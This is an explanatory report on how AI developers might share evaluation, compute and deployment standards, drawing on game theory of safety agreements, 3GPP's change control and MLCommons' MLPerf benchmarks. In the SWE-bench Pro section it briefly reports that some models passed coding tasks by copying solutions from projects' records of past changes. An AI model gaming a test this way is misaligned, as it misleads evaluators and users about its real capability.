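# Coordination bodies for shared evaluation, compute and deployment standards among AI developers

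## What a coordination body does and why rivals join one

A coordination body is an organisation through which competing firms agree on shared rules, tests or technical designs. In the mobile-phone industry, for example, 3GPP plans the standards that phones and networks from different makers follow. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, researchers and hardware, but they also need comparable test results, compatible machines and software, and possibly common rules on when a model is safe to release.

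A coordination body mostly produces specifications, which are documents that state exactly what a product, test or message must do to count as compatible. For example, a laptop from one maker can join a network through another maker's router because both follow IEEE 802.11, the specification for Wi-Fi.

Coordination bodies differ in who runs them and in what they can do to a member that ignores the rules. Firms form and pay for a consortium, usually for one technology. MLCommons, for example, runs shared benchmarks for AI systems. A formal standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has permanent procedures, and national standards bodies vote on its standards. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets rules for its members and can examine and punish them, as FINRA does with American brokerage firms.

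Specifications can move from one kind of body to another. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of Adobe transferring its PDF format to ISO. ISO standards are formally voluntary, but governments write them into regulations and large companies require their suppliers to meet them.

### Evaluation, compute and deployment

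*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that people discussing the safety of frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time) often don't make clear what kind of standard they mean. AI developers might share three kinds of standard.

Evaluation standards specify how developers test a model, including the questions and the harness, the software that sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. Readers learn little from comparing two developers' scores if one allows ten attempts at each problem and the other allows one. Cihon proposed an international standard for measuring what AI systems can do, partly because applying a safety rule to dangerous systems requires an agreed way to identify them.

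Some compute standards specify how chips from different makers connect inside a data centre. Others would define how to count training compute, the number of calculations used to make a model. A developer may abandon several training runs before one succeeds, so a rule that applies above some amount of compute needs to specify whether the failed runs count.

Deployment standards cover both how a finished model exchanges messages with other software and what must be true before a developer releases it. Cihon sketched a safety rule that would apply before release, requiring researchers to complete a checklist before they began their research. In a later version, outside certifiers would check high-risk projects, perhaps by monitoring the use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time.

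### The saving from a common interface

Without a standard, connecting 10 AI applications to 50 tools, such as calendars, databases and code stores, requires a separate connector for each pair, or 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. Programmers call this the M × N problem. With a common interface, each application and each tool needs only one connector, or 10 + 50 = 60 in total. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to link AI models with other software, and the M × N problem was the reason for it, according to the company's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025).

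The saving grows with the number of rivals. An eleventh application needs 50 new connectors without a standard but only one with it. If there is only one application, connecting it to 50 tools takes 50 connectors without a standard and 51 with one, so a firm alone in its market does not have this reason to want a common interface.

The count assumes that every connector takes the same amount of work, and it may not explain why a given protocol spreads. The essay *Why LSP?* describes the same calculation for the Language Server Protocol, an older interface between code editors and programming languages, but rejects it as the explanation for that protocol's popularity.

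Connectors also need repair. If a calendar service changes how users log in and there is no standard, ten application teams each rewrite their calendar connector, probably in ten slightly different ways. This is a duplicated change, in which parties that did not coordinate solve the same problem separately and often incompatibly. With a common interface, the calendar's own programmers make the repair once. Changes can still be duplicated within the standard. If the interface lacks a feature and three firms each add a private version of it, their products may stop working together. A coordination body therefore needs change control, a procedure by which members propose a change to the specification, check it against other changes, approve it and record it.

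Cheaper connection could also make AI development less safe. Cihon expects efficient deployment to draw more money into AI research, and he acknowledges the worry that faster progress would push developers to race and take less care. He answers that standards can also include safety rules and build trust between developers. Whether firms would follow such rules depends on what each firm gains by breaking them.

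### When an agreement holds by itself

Suppose two developers each choose between protocol A and protocol B for connecting their models to tools. The figures in this and later tables are invented profits in millions of dollars, with Firm 1's listed first in each cell.

| | Firm 2 picks A | Firm 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 picks A** | 10, 10 | 4, 4 |
| **Firm 1 picks B** | 4, 4 | 10, 10 |

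If Firm 1 expects Firm 2 to pick A, it earns 10 by picking A and 4 by picking B. If it expects Firm 2 to pick B, it does best by picking B too. Firm 2 is in the same position. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Once both firms have settled on A, neither gains by leaving, so nobody has to police the agreement. They still need a way to settle on one protocol, because A and B are equally good and a mismatch leaves each firm with 4 instead of 10. Cihon calls such standards network standards, which may need an institution to set them up but not to keep them going.

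Firms usually prefer one option to the other. Firm 1 may have built its products around A, or own patents that every user of A must license, while Firm 2 has a similar stake in B.

| | Firm 2 picks A | Firm 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 picks A** | 10, 7 | 4, 4 |
| **Firm 1 picks B** | 4, 4 | 7, 10 |

Either agreement is still better for both firms than no agreement, and once it was made, neither firm would gain by breaking it alone, but reaching one is harder. If both hold out for their favourite, each earns 4. If they choose without talking, one equilibrium has each firm picking its favourite two times in three. They then match in only four cases out of nine and earn 6 each on average, which is less than the 7 either would get by agreeing to the other's favourite. So even firms that want to match can benefit from a place to bargain.

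Cihon uses 5G mobile networks as an example. Every country stood to gain from a single global standard, but countries whose firms owned patents in the standard stood to gain more. He cites an estimate that the American firm Qualcomm held about 15 per cent of 5G patents and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, held about 10 per cent.

### When each firm gains by breaking the rule

Now suppose both firms promise to hold back each new model for three months of safety tests, but a firm that skips the tests reaches customers first.

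| | Firm 2 keeps the rule | Firm 2 breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 keeps the rule** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **Firm 1 breaks the rule** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Firm 2 keeps the testing rule, Firm 1 earns 8 by keeping it and 10 by breaking it. If Firm 2 breaks the rule, Firm 1 earns 2 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. Firm 1 earns 2 more by breaking it in either case, and Firm 2 faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms break the rule and earn 4, although both could have earned 8. Neither firm gets ahead, because both skipped the tests, and their models are riskier.

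A penalty can change this, though a promise will not. Since a breach gains a firm 2, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 2. If the coordination body detects every breach, a fine of 3 is enough. A firm that breaks the rule alone then ends with 7, when complying would have given it 8, and a firm that breaks it along with its rival ends with 1, when complying would have given it 2. If the body detects half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 4.

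Cihon calls rules of this sort enforced standards and gives ISO 14001 as an example. It sets out how a firm should manage its effects on the environment, and certification requires regular audits. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet by 2017 there were over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, largely because a certificate improves a firm's reputation with regulators. This is decent evidence that firms will pay to follow a rule when outsiders check and reward compliance. It is weaker evidence that such rules achieve their aims, and Cihon says the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. He also doubted that a similar standard would arise unprompted for safety in basic AI research, because that research is too far from any sale for customers to demand one.

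The same year, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examined when AI companies would keep such a rule without being forced to. All three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation. They argue that customers, liability law and regulation, which ordinarily give firms reasons to make safe products, are each weaker for AI. Buyers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but Askell and her colleagues think these companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety because law and the market already make them bear more of the cost of failure.

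Their condition for cooperation is short. Let *p* be the probability, in Firm 1's estimate, that Firm 2 will keep the rule. Firm 1 should keep it too when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*·b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·d*

Firm 1's payoff is *a* if both firms keep the rule, *b* if only Firm 1 keeps it, *c* if only Firm 1 breaks it and *d* if both break it. Cooperation becomes more likely with more trust (a higher *p*), more to gain from keeping the rule together (a higher *a*), a smaller loss for the firm that keeps it alone (a higher *b*), less to gain from cheating (a lower *c*) and a worse result when both cheat (a lower *d*).

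With the numbers in the safety table, the left side is 2 + 6*p* and the right side is 4 + 6*p*. The right side is larger whatever *p* is, so Firm 1 breaks the rule even if it trusts Firm 2 completely. Trust matters only if the payoffs change. Suppose the risk of lawsuits cuts a lone cheat's profit from 10 to 7. Firm 1 then earns more by keeping the rule if *p* is above two thirds. If customers also reward the careful firm, so that it earns 3 instead of 2 when it keeps the rule alone, the threshold falls to one half.

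Firms also have more reason to keep the rule if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they face it with every new model, and each responds to a breach by breaking the rule from then on. With the original numbers, a firm then does better by keeping the rule if it values a dollar of profit in the next round at more than a third of a dollar in this one. Askell and colleagues agree that repeated dilemmas are generally easier to solve than single ones, but add that very fast progress in AI could make the contest more like a single round.

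Their argument also depends on speed being valuable. They grant that late entrants often do better than pioneers, since latecomers can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. They present the paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. They also admit that "keep" and "break" are crude categories, because a firm can test a little less than it promised, or neglect safety without ever deciding to.

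### Competition, secrecy and differing incentives

Competition raises the reward for cheating. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be hardest when the leading firms are close together, because saving a little time can then change who is first. But the law also protects competition. A price war is a prisoner's dilemma for the firms in it, and customers benefit when the firms keep undercutting each other. Firms that meet to agree on safety tests could use the meeting to fix prices, so a coordination body has to keep safety work separate from pricing. In principle it can, since firms may agree on a minimum of safety work and still compete on everything else.

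Secrecy makes cheating harder to detect. If a body detects only one breach in ten, the fine in the example above must exceed 20, twice the largest profit in the table. But developers have reasons to keep inspectors and rivals out. Research results and code are often hard to separate from product plans, and rivals might learn competitively sensitive information, such as prices or release dates, that firms could use to compete less. Full openness can also be dangerous if it gives people who would misuse a system access to it. Cihon therefore favours partial openness, in which a firm makes a credible public commitment to a particular standard, so that rivals learn something about how the firm works without seeing the work itself. Askell and colleagues suggest that firms open up in small steps, each in return for a step by the others, so that no firm gains much from a single betrayal.

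Firms may have different incentives to follow a shared rule. A developer that thinks the dangers of AI are small sees little risk in skipping the tests a rule requires. A cautious rival knows this and expects to be the only one following the rule, so it has less reason to follow it. Some firms may also see no point in taking part. In 2019, Cihon found that Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that feeds into ISO's work on AI, and that the British committee had none.

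## How 3GPP plans releases and controls changes to the mobile standard

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) began with the specifications for 3G mobile networks, went on to 4G and 5G, and is now preparing 6G. Standards organisations from several parts of the world, including the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), run it jointly and publish its specifications as their own standards. 3GPP itself isn't a legal entity.

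Engineers from member companies write most of the standard. They meet in working groups, which report to three Technical Specification Groups: one for services and the overall system (SA), one for the core network and terminals (CT) and one for the radio link (RAN). These three groups approve the results at plenary meetings, usually once a quarter, and a permanent secretariat edits and files the documents. The rules they follow are in ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), which 3GPP calls TR 21.900.

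3GPP can't punish a firm that ignores a specification, but it rarely needs to, because a phone that sends the wrong messages can't join the network.

### Release dates several years ahead

3GPP groups its specifications into numbered releases. A firm can build a complete mobile system from the specifications in one release, and each later release adds functions. The dates below for Releases 15 to 20 come from 3GPP's *Releases*, and those for Release 21 come from the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026).

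| Release | No new functions after | Detailed protocols stable |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | March 2019 | June 2019 |
| 16 | July 2020 | July 2020 |
| 17 | March 2022 | June 2022 |
| 18 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
| 19 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| 20 | March 2027 (projected) | June 2027 (projected) |
| 21 | December 2028 (planned) | March 2029 (planned) |

The working methods recommend roughly one release a year. In practice, the end dates since Release 16 have been 18 to 24 months apart.

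As Jain and Chen (2026) explain in *3GPP Release 20*, Release 20 extends 5G but includes only studies of 6G. The first 6G specifications will come in Release 21. One of the Release 20 studies collects possible uses of 6G. In March 2026, it was about 80 per cent complete and listed more than 200 uses (Critical Communications Review, 2026).

3GPP settled the Release 21 timetable at its June 2026 plenary in Singapore, meeting the deadline it had set. For the radio link, Qualcomm (2026), which took part, reported that 3GPP plans to approve the 6G work item in March 2027, freeze the physical layer in September 2028 and the protocols in December 2028, and fix the exact message formats in March 2029. The core network architecture is due in June 2028. 3GPP treats all future dates as proposals, but chip designers can already plan for the first quarter of 2029.

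When 3GPP freezes the architecture of one release, its groups should propose dates for every stage of the next. They should also keep to a freeze date even if some features aren't ready. Otherwise, a firm with an unfinished feature could hold up every other firm's products. A late feature normally waits for the next release. If it needs only a few more months, the responsible group can ask for an exception, which generally lasts no longer than two plenary cycles, or about half a year. 3GPP may also move the freeze date if so many features are late that the release would contain little.

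### From a study to a frozen protocol

Work on a new feature often starts with a study item, in which a group examines whether the idea is feasible and writes a technical report. If the result is positive, members propose a work item, which authorises them to write or change specifications. ETSI says a work item needs a precise scope, a schedule, a named manager and at least four member organisations that support the work and are willing to take an active part in it. No substantial work may begin until a Technical Specification Group approves it. A single firm therefore can't take up the time of its rivals' engineers with a feature that nobody else wants.

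The specifications then follow in three stages:

- Stage 1 describes the service as a user would see it.
- Stage 2 sets out the architecture, meaning which parts of the network perform which functions and what information passes between them.
- Stage 3 defines the messages exactly, down to the individual bits.

Proximity Services, or ProSe, is a feature that has gone through this process. It lets nearby phones exchange data directly. Emergency services want it for places where the network doesn't reach. For example, a firefighter in a basement might get a message out through a colleague's phone on the stairs. The working group SA1 is responsible for requirements like this one. SA2, the architecture group, turns them into a design, including how the network authorises a phone to act as a relay. CT1 then writes the protocol between the phone and the core network.

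3GPP has extended ProSe, which is now in its third phase. CT1 reported that its protocol work on this phase was complete, according to Critical Comms' *3GPP freezes Release 19 and progress begins on 6G*. Critical Communications Review reported that by March 2026, SA2 had also completed the specifications for links relayed through several phones.

The first digit of a specification's version number shows its stage of development. It is 0 for an early draft, 1 once the group judges the text at least 60 per cent stable, and 2 at 80 per cent, when the group submits it for approval. After approval, the first digit is the release number, and members can change the text only through change control.

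The freeze comes later, in stages. Once a specification is frozen, members may not add or modify functions, except to make the documents of one release consistent with each other or when a plenary agrees by consensus that a case is exceptional. They may correct an error or serious ambiguity only if it makes the system mishandle a case that occurs often. The rule is strict because manufacturers build products almost in parallel with the writing of the specifications, so a late improvement could make finished chips incompatible. 3GPP still expects a considerable number of corrections for at least two years after a release ends.

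### The change request

Any member can propose a change by filling in a standard form, called a change request, and attaching the affected pages with the new wording marked. The entries below come from a 3GPP request to correct a list of the specifications a manufacturer needs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Release 1999 |
| Category | F (correction) |
| Clause affected | 6 |
| Reason for change | The list of specifications must be correct |
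| Summary of change | Adds a guide and a set of algorithms, removes nothing |
| Consequences if not approved | "List is wrong, risk of erroneous system implementation" |

In the consequences field, the proposer must explain what would go wrong if the group refused the change. Sometimes the answer is modest, as in a request to amend TR 21.900 itself, which 3GPP changes by the same procedure. The proposer wrote only that there would be no procedure for the case in question. The field matters more after a freeze, because members need to tell a serious fault from a preference.

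The category determines whether the group may consider the request, and a request without one fails automatically. Category B requests add or delete a feature, C requests modify how a feature works, D requests tidy the wording and F requests correct an error. Category A requests copy a change made in one release into a later one. For instance, an error in Release 17 probably also exists in Releases 18 and 19, so its correction comes with a matching request for each of them. The plenary approves or rejects these requests as a set.

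Another field is for listing the other specifications the change affects, with separate boxes for core specifications, tests, and operation and maintenance. For example, if a proposal adds a new value to a message, the specification for the receiving equipment must explain how to handle it, and the test specification must include a check for it. In principle, a working group can't send the request to the plenary until someone has examined these effects and either found none or written matching requests for every affected document.

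Each change request should cover a single technical topic, because the plenary accepts or rejects it as a whole. 3GPP never reuses a request's number, even after a rejection. According to 3GPP's *Change Requests*, a public database records every request that reaches a plenary. Anyone can therefore trace which specifications a project changed. For example, a work item with the code CH14 led to approved changes in at least seven specifications, nearly all in the series on charging and network management.

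### How 3GPP avoids duplicated changes

The main safeguard is that one group, SA2, owns the architecture. It divides each feature into building blocks, sends them to the groups that will do the detailed work, and looks for blocks that more than one feature can use. If ProSe and an emergency-alert feature both needed a phone's location, SA2 could have one group specify the location function for both. ETSI also tasks SA2 with verifying that all the necessary work takes place in 3GPP "without overlap between groups".

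Each specification has one group with ultimate responsibility for it and one editor, called the rapporteur. The rapporteur, who usually works for a member company, reviews every change request before the group agrees to it, partly to find and resolve clashes. Groups with a secondary interest must have a chance to comment. Groups communicate through liaison statements, formal letters from one group to another. For example, SA2 might ask the security group whether a phone that relays a message could also read it. The reply goes on file, so a later group can find it instead of answering the question again.

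Two members sometimes propose changes to the same clause. Suppose the clause requires a phone to wait 10 seconds before retrying a failed connection. Firm A proposes 2 seconds for emergency calls, and Firm B proposes 30 seconds when the network is overloaded. Under 3GPP's rules, neither firm's change request should include the other's change, but the firms should resolve any interaction between the two changes before presenting their requests. The responsible group must also check that a manufacturer could implement both changes without contradiction.

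In this case, no manufacturer could, because an emergency call on an overloaded network would have to wait both 2 seconds and 30. The rapporteur points this out, and the firms agree on a wait of 2 seconds for every emergency call, 30 seconds for other calls on an overloaded network, and 10 seconds for all remaining calls. One request goes forward with the merged wording and the other lapses. If each firm had instead put its own rule into its phones, operators would have had to deal with both.

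The example is invented, but 3GPP's archive contains many smaller changes to a shared clause. At one early plenary, a request to reword the opening of TR 21.900 described the rules as applying to the specification groups and their sub-groups. A later document from the same meeting named the working groups separately, as the 2022 edition still does. The change in wording was probably a clarification rather than the result of a dispute between rivals.

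3GPP is moving part of this work to software tools. For some stage 3 files, members now make their changes in a shared code repository, and the form must contain a link to the proposed edit, according to 3GPP's *21.900v20.0.0*. Such tools can detect two edits to the same line but are less likely to detect contradictory edits in different documents, so 3GPP still needs the rapporteur.

### Commercial conflict and delay

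These procedures don't remove the conflict between firms that agree on the need for one standard but each prefer their own. In *Standard Setting Committees*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, Simcoe (2010) measured how much such conflict delays standards. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet. Participants from private companies made up roughly 50 per cent of the IETF in 1993 and over 80 per cent by 2001. The IETF decides by "rough consensus", which requires support from well over half of the active participants, so firms that dislike a proposal can delay it.

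Delay caused by commercial conflict is hard to separate from delay caused by technical difficulty, because commercially important standards may also be technically harder. Simcoe therefore compared documents that the IETF endorses as standards with those it publishes only as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same committee, but firms have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. If commercial conflict causes delay, a more commercial committee should take longer over its standards but not over its other documents.

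His sample contained 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. He measured how commercial a committee was by the share of e-mail domains on its mailing list that belonged to private organisations, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The average standard took 774 days, and the average unendorsed document took 595. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard, relative to the unendorsed documents. The private share grew by about 30 points, which works out to 234 additional days.

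The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same committee, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point, implying a total delay of a little over five months. Authors can move a contested proposal from the standards track to the unendorsed one, which would make the two groups less comparable. When he used a method that allows for this, the estimate rose to 12.3 days per point. None of these figures comes from 3GPP, whose committees have always been more commercial than the early IETF.

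Some delay is useful, because a technology can improve while the committee argues. In Simcoe's model, the delay becomes excessive when firms gain privately from having their own design chosen and can't cheaply compensate the losers. The effect in the data was largest for applications and other protocols close to new products, and weaker for the basic protocols underneath, which had already settled.

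In *Competing Through Cooperation*, Leiponen (2008) studied how firms gain influence in 3GPP. She followed firms over time and used two events, a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms, to help separate the effect of a firm's connections from the tendency of ambitious firms to join many groups. Firms that took part in outside industry consortia contributed more to new 3GPP specifications, and the contacts they made there helped them with change requests to existing ones. An earlier version, *Competing through cooperation* (Leiponen, 2006), also found that firms at the centre of the technical committees could gain further influence through change requests.

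Any member may submit a change request, but members don't have equal influence. Some of the bargaining happens elsewhere, among firms that can afford to attend more meetings. Leiponen recommends that consortia stay open to everyone in the industry and keep their fees low enough for small firms. Outsiders can study the problem using 3GPP's records. *3rd Generation Partnership Project*, by Johansson, Foukaki and Kärreman, uses 152,959 decisions about changes to examine how a firm's influence relates to its number of partners.

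### Patents in the standard

A firm that persuades 3GPP to adopt its design may own patents that every manufacturer then needs. Suppose two designs work equally well, but the unpatented one would cost a manufacturer $1 more per phone. Before the freeze, the patent owner can charge about $1 at most. After the freeze, manufacturers have designed their chips around the patented method, and switching would cost them $15 per phone. The owner could now demand almost $15 for the same invention, a problem economists call hold-up.

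Standards bodies try to prevent it by requiring participants to disclose relevant patents and to license the essential ones on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, as Simcoe describes. A patent is essential if nobody can follow the specification without using it. If the owner commits to these terms before the freeze, manufacturers can accept the design without giving the owner an unlimited claim on their profits. The owner still earns royalties, so it has a reason to offer its best work to its rivals.

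Both safeguards are incomplete. ETSI publishes the patents that firms declare to be essential or potentially essential, but it doesn't search for others, check whether a declared patent is essential or guarantee that the list is complete. A manufacturer may therefore face a long list without knowing how many of the patents it needs to license. The promise of "reasonable" terms also doesn't set a price, so firms still go to court over what they owe.

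### Conditions that AI developers share and lack

AI developers resemble phone makers where their products have to connect to other software. But a phone is almost worthless without a network, while a chatbot can answer questions without communicating with a rival's product. The comparison is even weaker for safety tests, because a developer can skip them and still have a working model to sell.

The mobile industry also plans around slow and expensive equipment. 3GPP agreed in June 2026 on dates that run to March 2029, while AI developers release new models every few months. A model-testing specification that took 18 months to write might be out of date when it appeared. The fixed freeze date could still be useful on a shorter cycle. For example, developers might freeze a set of tests for three months and hold every late proposal for the next version. But Simcoe found the most delay where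 new commercial products were appearing fastest, and a committee of AI developers would be working in that kind of area.

AI developers may find 3GPP's openness harder to copy than its timetable. 3GPP's members show their proposals to all their rivals, and a rapporteur can find conflicts between proposals only if firms share them. Firms can accept this because patents let them publish a design and still collect royalties from those who use it. Much of an AI developer's advantage, by contrast, lies in training methods that it keeps secret. Some test questions also have to stay private, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.

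3GPP can require four supporters before it starts work because it has many members. If there are only five or six developers of frontier models, the same rule would require most of them to agree before work could start.

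## MLCommons and shared benchmarks for speed and safety

A phone maker soon finds out if its phone doesn't follow 3GPP's specifications, because the phone can't join the network. A developer that tests its model in an unusual way gets no such warning, because it still has a score that looks like everyone else's.

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

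The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model must decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

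| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's preferred harness than with maximum effort in the standard one.

Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers, and the other harness to find out how well a model does with its own developer's tools. OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize now plans to report both scores with clear labels. The labels matter because many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6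 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

The questions can also be faulty. In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and automatic tests check the results. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher, making the final judgment, classed 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others were so lenient that incomplete solutions could pass.

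A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70 per cent. Frontier models had reached 80.3 per cent, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Lenient tests probably explain part of this, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

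OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, but OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem in the project's repository and got no reply. In 3GPP, a member could have filed a change request about such a problem, and the responsible group would have had to deal with it.

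### How MLPerf times a training run

MLCommons is a consortium that maintains benchmarks under agreed rules. Its MLPerf tests, which began in 2018, measure the speed of AI hardware and software. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model.

In June 2026, MLCommons (2026) published training results for 95 systems entered by 24 organisations. Most of the entrants sell chips, servers or cloud computing. Google and Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, took part, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

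Each test measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality. Examples processed per second would be a simpler measure, but some changes raise this rate and still make training take longer, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, the paper that introduced the suite. For example, a system that processes 1,000 examples a second would take 100 minutes to train a model that needs 6 million examples to reach the target. Larger batches might raise the speed to 1,500 examples a second, but if the model then needed 10.8 million examples, training would take 120 minutes.

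Training times also vary by chance because training involves random choices. Submitters therefore run each test several times, discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. If five runs take 96, 101, 102, 103 and 118 minutes, the result is 102. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining error at very roughly 2.5 per cent either way for image tests and 5 per cent for others, so a 3 per cent lead on a language test may be due to chance. The required number of runs varies widely between tests. In the older v3.0, the minimum was 40 for a test on medical images but only 3 for the large language model, according to Dell Technologies, so discarding the fastest and slowest could leave only one run.

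MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, submitters must all train the same model as the reference version, so that the results compare hardware or software systems. They may still adjust some settings. AMD explains that in one recent test these were the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up (a gentle start to training). The open division allows a different model or training method.

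The server maker HPE showed in June how much such choices can matter. Its initial run of the Llama 3.1 405B test took 475 minutes on a single rack of Nvidia chips. On the same rack, shortening the warm-up cut the time to 158 minutes, and also reducing the batch size cut it to 50. If HPE had compared its 50 minutes with a rival's 475, a reader might have concluded that its hardware was nine times faster. HPE entered the improved runs in the open division.

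### One result from June 2026

The June round introduced a test based on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network and uses only 37 billion parameters at a time.

CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran this test on clusters of three sizes. Its times appear in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), a collection of the submitters' own statements. The last two columns below are calculated from these times.

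| Nvidia GPUs | Minutes to target | Minutes if speed grew in step with GPUs | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 5.54 | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 2.77 | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.39 | 276 |

CoreWeave describes this as "near-linear scaling". That is fair for the first doubling of chips, which delivered about 90 per cent of the ideal speed. With four times the original number of chips, training was 2.7 times as fast, or 69 per cent of the ideal, and used 46 per cent more chip time. The gap is much too large to be noise. A customer paying by the GPU-hour would prefer the smallest cluster, though one in a hurry might still choose the largest. The times do not cover the full training of DeepSeek-V3, because the test ends when the model reaches a set quality target.

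MLCommons checks the results but doesn't endorse the firms' statements about them. ASUSTeK's statement, for example, describes one of its results in this training round as an "inference task" and gives the score, 6.584, without a unit. Firms also choose which tests to enter, so a firm whose chip does badly on a test can leave it out. When MLCommons published inference results in April 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top spots. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found the results only partly comparable because the three had used different systems, models and scenarios.

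### Review by competitors

Submitters provide their code and logs as well as their times, and their rivals inspect them before publication. Under MLCommons rules as of 2024, each submitter must review at least one other. The organisers rank submitters by number of results and pair them in that order, so the firms with the most results check each other.

Suppose Firm B notices that Firm A's program reads the training data in an order the rules forbid. Firm B files an objection citing the lines of code and the rule. Firm A can admit the fault and fix it, or defend itself before a review committee that includes every submitter. The committee looks for what the rules call "grudging consensus". If it finds none, each submitting organisation gets one vote. People from outside the submitting firms vote only to break a tie, and if none of them will, a random number generator decides. If the committee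 upholds the objection and rejects Firm A's fix, it can ask Firm A to withdraw the result or move it to the open division. The process takes less than five weeks from submission to publication.

A and B both vote on A's case. MLCommons calls this a "balance of interests" and doesn't try to avoid conflicts of interest, because the committee is made up of competitors. This gives the people best able to spot a trick a strong reason to look for one. It works less well if many voters share an interest. AMD counted ten partners that submitted results on its chips in June 2026, and a rule that limits each corporate group to one vote wouldn't stop ten separate companies from siding with their supplier. But some of them have divided loyalties. Dell and Cisco, for example, also entered systems with Nvidia chips.

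The committee's debates and votes are confidential, but the code and results become public. Any member can still challenge a published result over a fault if correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5 per cent. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the complaint, and if they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

MLPerf Inference also has audits, and *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lets the auditor go beyond the listed checks and examine anything that looks suspicious. MLCommons cannot impose fines, but it owns the MLPerf name. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a firm that advertises a score without submitting it for review to say that the score is unverified. This penalty is mild and works only if customers care whether a score is verified.

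### Adding and retiring tests

Old tests lose their value as the industry moves to other kinds of model. MLCommons lists 17 training tests up to version 5.0, and it had dropped ten of them by that version. It dropped the translation tests early, then one on the board game Go, and later the well-known image test ResNet-50. The next version replaced BERT, a 2018 language model that AMD called obsolete compared with modern ones.

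The procedure for changing the tests resembles 3GPP's but runs on a shorter schedule. Twenty-eight weeks before the submission date, a working group decides how many tests it can handle, then considers members' proposals to add or remove subjects. It may add at most two tests per round. Under the standard timetable, the model is final 20 weeks before submission, the code is complete at 16 weeks, and bug fixes stop at 4 weeks. Hardware makers can then tune their systems without worrying that the test will change.

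The training and inference groups may both want a test on the same subject, so MLCommons appoints one person to manage its addition across all the groups and keep them from building two incompatible versions. A task force designs the test. An advisory board, meant to bring in opinions from people who don't submit results, must approve it. The working group then accepts or rejects it by consensus, or by a vote if consensus fails.

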